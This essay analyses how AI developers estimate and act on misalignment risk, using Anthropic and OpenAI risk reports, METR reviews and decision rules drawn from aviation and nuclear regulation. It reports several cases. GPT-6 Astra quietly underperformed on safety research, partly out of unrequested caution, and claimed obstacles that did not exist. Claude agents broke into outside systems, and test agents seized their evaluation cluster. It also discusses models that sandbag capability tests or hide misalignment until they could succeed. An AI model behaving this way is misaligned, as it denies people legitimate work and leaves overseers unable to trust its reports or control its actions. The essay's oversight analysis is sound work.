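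New training methods can produce failures that old tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods, which failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited use. The safety record of models that worked for minutes would have been a poor guide to one that worked for much longer.

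Developers may also apply the premise selectively. After discovering that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organisation's computer, Anthropic said that many of the behaviours involved had "changed considerably" as its training evolved (quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*). That may well be true, but training that changes behaviour enough to make an old failure less relevant may also make an old success less relevant. To use both arguments, Anthropic has to explain why the bad behaviour should change between generations while the absence of severe misalignment should persist.

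A more capable model has more options, even if it was trained with the same methods. If an assistant can't find its way around a company's network, its behavior gives no evidence about what it would do if it could. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its August assessment.

There is also no earlier model that supports both the similarity premise and the detection premise well. Anthropic can be most confident that it would have noticed misalignment in its weakest models, because they had little ability to hide it, but those models are the least like the new ones. The most recent models are the most similar, but any misbehaviour in them is the most likely to have gone unnoticed. Treating all the earlier models as a single record obscures this problem, because both premises then seem to be supported, even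 though the support for detection comes from the old models and the support for similarity comes from the recent ones.

### A gap that the previous model did not have

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a case that bears on both premises. Its researchers had noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. thezvi quotes the company's account at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

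OpenAI measured the problem with pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings, states that the gap was still 5 percentage points without the runs in which Astra openly refused. When runs whose written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help were also excluded, it was 4.7 points. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only after OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. These doubts therefore seem closely connected to the drop, though this doesn't prove that they caused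 it.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically, for example to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. The simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. Some tasks involved training models to evade monitors, which resembles work that a model learns to refuse. This explanation makes the finding less sinister, but it doesn't excuse the concealment. As the researcher Neel Nanda objected, an aligned model would have told the user that it didn't want to help.

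Anyone who relied on the similarity premise here would have wrongly predicted from Sol's record that Astra would have no gap. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause. Developers who don't know which part of training produced a behaviour can't easily tell which later models are similar enough to earlier ones to lack it.

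OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to flag the behaviour. People found it only because the shortfall was large enough to disrupt their work. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. If Astra had completed 15% of the items instead of 10%, staff might well have attributed the shortfall to ordinary variation.

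OpenAI had already accepted in Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes OpenAI's statement in the same card that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

The case is still only indirect evidence about Anthropic's argument, because the models came from another company and the misbehaviour was far milder than the severe, pervasive kind that Anthropic considers very unlikely. Milder failures may be easier to miss because they do less damage, but a severe failure that includes deliberate concealment could be even harder to notice.

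### What Anthropic noticed late

Anthropic's logs provide a more direct test of the detection premise. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

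Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a relevant set. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found the missing set and, in it, a fourth incident, which involved the early version of Opus 4.6 and had happened in January. Anthropic had published a risk assessment of Opus 4.6 in February, and METR had reviewed it in March, before anyone had discovered the incident.

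Anthropic is less worried by this incident than by the other three, partly because the model tried several times to abandon the task before attacking the machine. The model also seems to have believed that the machine was part of the exercise. The incident was therefore not an example of severe hidden misalignment, but it shows that "we would have noticed" depends on whether someone searched the right logs, and not only on how well a model can hide.

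Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but with so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 47% at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to incidents like these, in which the models left a plain record of what they did.

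Training can make a detection rate go out of date. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Suppose a model might misbehave in 100 ways, and monitors can detect 80 of them. Developers train against those 80 and eliminate 72, leaving eight detectable kinds of misbehaviour and 20 hidden ones. The share of kinds that the monitors can detect falls from 80% to 29%, even though the monitors haven't changed and the model has improved.

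Something similar can happen to the written reasoning that monitors read. According to the contents list of thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed that grading during training had put considerable pressure on models' reasoning, and that one production training run had trained directly on misaligned behaviour. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, clean reasoning becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing such problems, but these problems weaken the premise that a clean record means the same thing for each generation of models.

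### METR's reviews

Anthropic's overall rating of the risk from its models has risen gradually. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's deployed models as very low but not fully negligible. In April 2026, after assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August the rating rose to "low". Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

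METR reviewed three of these misalignment assessments. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the pilot report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with this conclusion after getting more access than in any of its earlier evaluations.

For the March 2026 review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared text that it had removed from the public version. METR also drew on its own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete, and on early results from unpublished tests. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly but wanted more analysis in places. (Its review in May concerned the separate risk from automated research.)

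The October 2026 review was much more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk from the July models was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

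There are three main reasons to expect that a model won't cause a catastrophe: it has no tendency to, the developer would stop it, or it isn't able to. Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence for the first inadequate and had doubts about the second, so their agreement rested mainly on the model's inability to cause one. In the detection arithmetic, they were unsure that d was high, and if d is low, the clean record of earlier models adds little evidence that a new model is safe.

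Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove text, though it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. A reviewer with access to staff and raw data might have found stronger or weaker evidence for the safeguards.

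### Why a capability argument expires

A safety argument based on a model's limited ability can be sound but last only a few months. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would cause a catastrophe if it could, and a 1% chance that it could. The risk is 0.05%. If the next model has the same tendencies but a 50% chance of being able to cause one, the risk is 2.5%, or 50 times as high. Evidence that a model has good tendencies might carry over to a similar successor, but evidence that it lacks an ability doesn't, because developers are trying to make the successor more able.

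How long the argument holds depends on how fast models improve. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's finding that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. A safety margin that would once have lasted two years might therefore last one.

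Delays use up part of that time. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October, 97 days after the date Anthropic's assessment applied to. By then, Anthropic had released Opus 5, which the assessment did not cover.

The margin may have been thin even in July. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

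Anthropic had foreseen part of this problem. Before publishing its assessment of Opus 4.6, it committed to writing a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". Eight months later, its outside reviewers were relying mainly on such an assessment because they found it more convincing than the evidence about the models' tendencies and safeguards.

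### Good behaviour that lasts until it matters

Suppose a model would act against its developers only once it was likely to succeed. Until then it does honest work, because misbehaving early would lead to retraining or withdrawal. Its record is the same as a safe model's, so no one can use it to tell them apart. In the formula, d is zero for this kind of misalignment, however long the developer watches.

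Suppose the 5% prior consists of a 4% chance that the model is misaligned and careless and a 1% chance that it is misaligned and strategic. If the developer would notice carelessness 80% of the time, finding nothing reduces the total risk to 1.9%, not the 1% calculated earlier. If the developer would always notice carelessness, finding nothing would rule out careless misalignment and so raise the chance of strategic misalignment slightly, from 1% to 1.04%.

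This doesn't make strategic misalignment likely. A bookkeeper who plans to steal after being promoted to treasurer has the same record as an honest one, but companies promote bookkeepers because they know from many past treasurers that such plans are uncommon. Developers have no comparable base rate for AI models, since few models, if any, have had a realistic chance of succeeding at such a plan. The 1% figure therefore has to come from some understanding of what training produces.

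When Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the misalignment would have been easy to detect. This suggests that well-hidden misalignment is hard to create, at least on purpose and in models of that ability. But Anthropic became less confident in this evidence after the Hugging Face hack, an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation. The evidence is also limited because full-scale training searches through far more possible behaviours than a research team can design.

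A more practical reply is that strategic good behaviour requires abilities that developers can test for. The model has to work out when it is being watched, keep a plan out of its written reasoning, and behave consistently across thousands of separate conversations. If it can't do these things, strategy can't explain its clean record, and the record counts as evidence again. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is meant to rule out the strategic explanation in this way.

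The reply works for models that are clearly too weak. It replaces a question about hidden aims, which nobody can observe, with one about performance, which testers can measure. It also makes a prediction that can fail, since the reassurance would no longer hold if a model did well on such tests.

A strategic model would have a reason to do badly on these tests. Suppose few safe models have the abilities in question. If tests that detect those abilities 90% of the time found none, the 1% would fall to about 0.1%. If the model's deliberate failures cut the detection rate to 20%, the same result would reduce the 1% only to about 0.8%. A bad score may show only that the model didn't use an ability, although a good score does show that it has one. Developers can make holding back harder by training a model specifically to do well on the test, and they can test it repeatedly during training to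 look for abilities that appear gradually. Neither precaution is certain to work, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

The reply also covers some dangers better than others. In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to act reliably and avoid detection over a long period. The evidence gave less reassurance about harms that could result from a single action. A model too unreliable to hide for a year might still cause such a harm by succeeding once, and tests of average performance are poorly suited to ruling that out.

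## From a probability to a decision on release

A developer that has estimated how likely its next model is to cause harm still has to decide whether to release it. People who use weather forecasts face the same kind of choice, and the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström described a rule for it in 1922.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a fruit grower can protect an orchard from frost tonight by paying C for heating. A frost would otherwise destroy fruit worth L, and the chance of frost is p. Heating costs C whatever the weather, while not heating costs p × L on average. The grower should therefore heat when p × L is greater than C, which means when

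p > C / L.

Suppose an AI developer suspects a flaw in a finished model. Delaying the release to fix it would cost $10 million, and releasing the model with the flaw could cause $5 billion of harm. The threshold for delaying is a 0.2% chance of harm, which is $10 million divided by $5 billion. If the forecast chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is $5 million and the developer should release the model, but if it is 0.3%, the expected harm is $15 million and the developer should delay.

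L is the loss that the precaution would prevent, so if engineers had only a 50% chance of fixing the flaw during the delay, the threshold would rise to 0.4%. L also has to include everyone's losses, not just the developer's. A developer that expected to pay only $500 million of the damage, because it would go bankrupt or victims couldn't prove the cause, would set its threshold at 2%, which is ten times too high. The rule also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain loss of the same average size. A lower threshold is reasonable if nobody could repair or compensate for the loss.

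### A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten

If a forecast of 0.1% could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. The forecast alone therefore doesn't settle whether to release, even though 0.1% seems low enough.

| True chance of harm | Average harm if released | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.5 million | Release |
| 0.1% | $5 million | Release |
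| 1% | $50 million | Delay |

If harm rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, the average chance of harm is 0.37% and the developer should delay. If the middle rate has an 80% probability and the others 10% each, the average is 0.18% and the developer should release. Both averages are above the central forecast of 0.1% because the high rate raises the average far more than the low rate reduces it.

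The rule therefore requires the forecaster's average, but the 0.1% in "0.1%, give or take a factor of ten" is usually the middle of a range. Many published estimates of AI risk, including those on the AIRO dashboard, are medians, which can be well below the average.

### What more evidence is worth

If the three rates are equally likely, the developer's best choice is to delay, at a cost of $10 million. If it could learn the true rate first, it would delay only when the rate was 1%. Its average cost would fall to (0.5 + 5 + 10) / 3, or about $5.2 million, so learning the rate is worth up to $4.8 million. If the middle rate instead has an 80% probability, the developer would release without learning the true rate. Learning it is then worth $4 million, because it removes a one-in-ten chance of releasing a model with a 1% risk.

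Real tests provide less information. Suppose hired attackers would break 80% of models with the 1% risk and 10% of the others. If the three rates are equally likely and the attackers fail, the average risk drops to 0.15% and the developer can release. It is worth spending up to about $1.7 million on this test, including any cost of waiting for the result. If the attackers would break only half of the models with the 1% risk, the average risk after they failed would be 0.26%. The developer would then delay whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing for this decision, though it might still help engineers find the flaw.

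### Permission to fly farther

Aviation regulators use operating records to set numerical limits on what aircraft may do. American rules long kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing some of them to fly up to 120 minutes away, and in 1988 up to 180. Under this system, known as ETOPS, the permitted distance depends partly on how often the aircraft's type of engine shuts down in flight across the world's fleet.

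The last column gives the chance of losing both engines, assuming that engines fail independently and that the first fails at the farthest permitted point. For flights beyond 180 minutes, the calculation uses a limit of 330 minutes.

| Permitted flying time from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines, per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million |
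| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 420 million |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 910 million |

The 180-minute limit is 0.00002 shutdowns per engine-hour. At that rate, the chance that either engine shuts down in a given hour is 2 × 0.00002, and the chance that the other then fails within three hours is 3 × 0.00002. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 in a billion. Regulators couldn't measure such a low rate directly, but they can measure single shutdowns, because the usual minimum record of 250,000 engine-hours would contain about five at the limit.

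The calculation fails if one mistake disables both engines. ETOPS rules therefore limit when the same mechanic can do the same work on both engines. Airlines must also monitor their own engine shutdowns. If an airline's 12-month rate exceeds a set level (0.03 per 1,000 engine-hours for most 180-minute flights), the airline must look for common causes and report to the FAA within 30 days.

A manufacturer can also qualify without a service record. When the Boeing 777 entered service in 1995, it already had permission to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, based on its design and an extensive test programme. This is closer to an AI developer's position before release, but Boeing's engineers knew far more about how engines fail than anyone knows about how AI models fail.

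### Scoring near-accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has scored near-accidents since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Plants must report certain failures, usually within 60 days. Analysts enter each serious one into a computer model of that plant, mark the broken equipment as failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to core damage.

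Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. If the other generator had a 1 in 50 chance of failing and staff had a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time, the event scores 1 in 1,000. The Commission calls an event a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. There had been no catastrophic leak, but analysts scored the condition at about 6 in 1,000.

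The Commission doesn't decide whether a plant may run from these scores alone. Its inspectors rate their findings on a related scale, from green (an increase of less than one in a million in the yearly chance of core damage) through white and yellow to red (an increase of more than one in 10,000). Worse findings lead to more inspections, and the Commission can order a plant to shut down.

AI has no agreed unit of exposure like the engine-hour, and developers don't have to report every failure along with how much their models were used. AI models are also often replaced within months, whereas an engine type may fly for decades. No one has a tested model of how an AI incident would grow into a catastrophe. Analysts calculated how close Davis-Besse came to disaster, but nobody can do the same for the four cases Anthropic has disclosed in which its models entered other organisations' systems.

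Operators of smaller systems can use this method now. If an attacker gets past the refusals of the electricity supplier's model and only the access control protects customers' records, the supplier can treat the event as a precursor. If the access control fails against one in 200 such attacks, the supplier would score the event at 0.5%. A few such events a month would be a reason to restrict the model long before any data leaked.

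### Forecasts that AI rules require

The European Commission's code of practice requires signatories to forecast when their models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far. Signatories define the tiers mainly by what a model can do, and must include at least one that their models haven't reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and group forecasts. They must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

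This is a forecasting duty, and a regulator could later score a distribution of dates. However, each company defines its own tiers, so two companies' forecasts may not be comparable. The public may not see the forecasts, since signatories send their full documents to the Commission's AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires a risk report every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe covered, the company must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. It must also give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk, but it doesn't have to state a probability or a maximum acceptable risk. Each report must review past decisions and changes in safeguards. Anthropic needn't check whether its earlier risk estimates were right, though doing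 so would give it a track record as a forecaster.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had firmer rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, it could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this approach. Anthropic's reason was that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the least careful set the pace.

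Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise depends on a forecast about rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic has little evidence about those models, and it has an interest in what the forecast concludes.

A forecast can be enough to meet the threshold. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double their earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. On 10 November 2026 the company told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier Anthropic had written that its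 newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The statements are compatible, but they leave a gap in the policy on outside review. Review is compulsory if a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for it. If the company met the threshold by expectation, it is unclear whether any current model counts as crossing it, so review may not be compulsory unless the trust asks.

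Acting on a forecast is better than waiting for proof, since safeguards take time to build, but developers have struggled to show that they can forecast well enough. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety margin in scale below a threshold. According to Anthropic (2026), the company admitted in 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods. It then replaced the requirement with informal estimates.

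### What "very low" means

Anthropic's risk reports state their conclusions in words, such as the "low" rating of August 2026. People attach very different probabilities to such words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant about 65%. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

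The gap can be much larger for rare events. European drug regulators use "very rare" for side effects in fewer than one in 10,000 patients. When Dianne Berry, Peter Knapp and Theo Raynor asked people what the term meant, the average answer was about 4%, at least 400 times too high. An official definition helps only a little if readers have to look it up. David Budescu and colleagues found that people given the UN climate panel's definitions still read its probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced this error.

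In the example of the $10 million delay, a manager who read "very low" as 0.01% would release the model, and one who read it as 1% would delay it. A verbal rating can also leave the size of a change unclear. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from a new model "very low" but higher than before, and a reader can't tell whether it had risen by a tenth or tenfold.

Verbal ratings are even harder to combine. The August conclusion that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" is based on four claims. Anthropic uses "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. If Anthropic had given numbers, readers could calculate how much the conclusion depends on the claims being independent.

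Murray and colleagues make a similar case for numbers. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the damage hardly changes, its makers know they have to revise it. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is much harder to prove wrong. A developer can publish an estimate as a range, such as "between 0.01% and 1%", which shows the uncertainty and lets readers see that the threshold of 0.2% lies inside it. This addresses the usual objection that a number looks more precise than the evidence behind it, and that a journalist may quote 0.1% without its range.

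### Forecasting one's own product

A developer's staff usually know most about its model, but they also gain most from a low estimate. They may own shares, want to see their work released, or fear losing customers to a rival. Even an honest person who examines worrying results more closely than reassuring ones will tend to produce low estimates, and Anthropic's follow-up to its survey could have had this effect.

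Developers also choose which questions forecasters answer, and can change them. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July change made clear that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's stated reason, that the idea had proved hard to define, is believable, but a March forecast of when the company would cross the threshold used a different definition from the current one.

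Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a better-defined case. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027, and declared the goal met in October. Outsiders could see the target and the deadline beforehand, which is good practice. But Anthropic made the comparison and graded the result itself, and its forecast can't be scored for accuracy because "moderate confidence" isn't a numerical probability.

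Any measure that decides a release also becomes a target. Anthropic gives the example of refusal rates in conversations about suicide, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every such question would score well but direct no one to help. Anthropic also warns that results can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice. A developer that tries several versions of a test and reports the best result can improve its score without making the model safer. ETOPS has a milder form of this problem, since an airline that cared only about its record could press pilots to keep a failing engine running.

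### Remedies and their costs

Publishing predictions before release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, prevents a developer from adjusting them afterwards. A developer could still predict 100 false refund promises per 100,000 conversations and take credit when only 40 occur, but a proper scoring rule would penalise the inflated forecast. Outsiders should choose some of the forecast questions, because the developer may pick only easy ones. Predictions about attacks could help attackers, so a developer might deposit those with an auditor and publish them later.

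Outside scoring reduces the conflict of interest but depends on access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who expect future reviews to have different terms. More access can also lead to more redactions. After METR's November study of Anthropic's research speed, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. The public then has to trust the reviewer instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the reviewer is independent and competent.

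Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers' criticism can also arrive after the decision, and it doesn't by itself stop a model's use. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a report before it goes to the board. When outside review is compulsory, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board getting it and have 30 days to comment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in AI companies. Embedded evaluators could raise objections earlier, though working alongside staff every day may make them less willing to object.

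Rules fixed in advance make it harder to explain away a bad result. The developer in the example could commit to a six-week delay if hired attackers succeed in more than three of 300 attempts. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi criticises the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy for having no such rule before release and for letting the company judge its own argument. Zvi argues that a company that badly wants to release a model can always produce a safety case that it finds convincing.

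That criticism is largely right, but fixed rules also fail. Developers write them before they understand the next model, so a rule may block a harmless release or permit a dangerous one. A company can also rewrite a rule when following it becomes expensive, as Anthropic's history shows. A workable compromise is to set the threshold in advance and let the board override it only with published reasons, which would also create a record of overrides.

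Anthropic's latest precautions lack such a number. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed development of its next model by six weeks, until January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress (Tahiti Infos, *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*). The company deserves credit for these costly steps. But unless it says what would satisfy it, outsiders can't tell in January whether it based its decision on the evidence or on the cost of waiting.

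Staged release limits the harm while a developer is still learning about the model, and confidence bootstrapping is one way to decide how large each stage should be. If harm grows in proportion to use, giving the model to 5% of users at first cuts the average harm in that stage to 5% of what a full release would cause. However, most users wait longer for the benefits. Staging offers little protection when a single user could cause the whole catastrophe, or when early users are carefully chosen and attackers arrive only later.

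A first stage without a major loss is also weak evidence about rare harms. A model with a 1% chance of causing the $5 billion loss in full use would have about a 0.05% chance of causing it among the first 5% of users. It would get through the first stage without that loss about 99.95% of the time, almost as often as a model with no risk. The developer learns something useful from the first stage only if it also counts more common warning signs, such as attacks that only the last safeguard stopped, and decides beforehand how many would make it halt the release.
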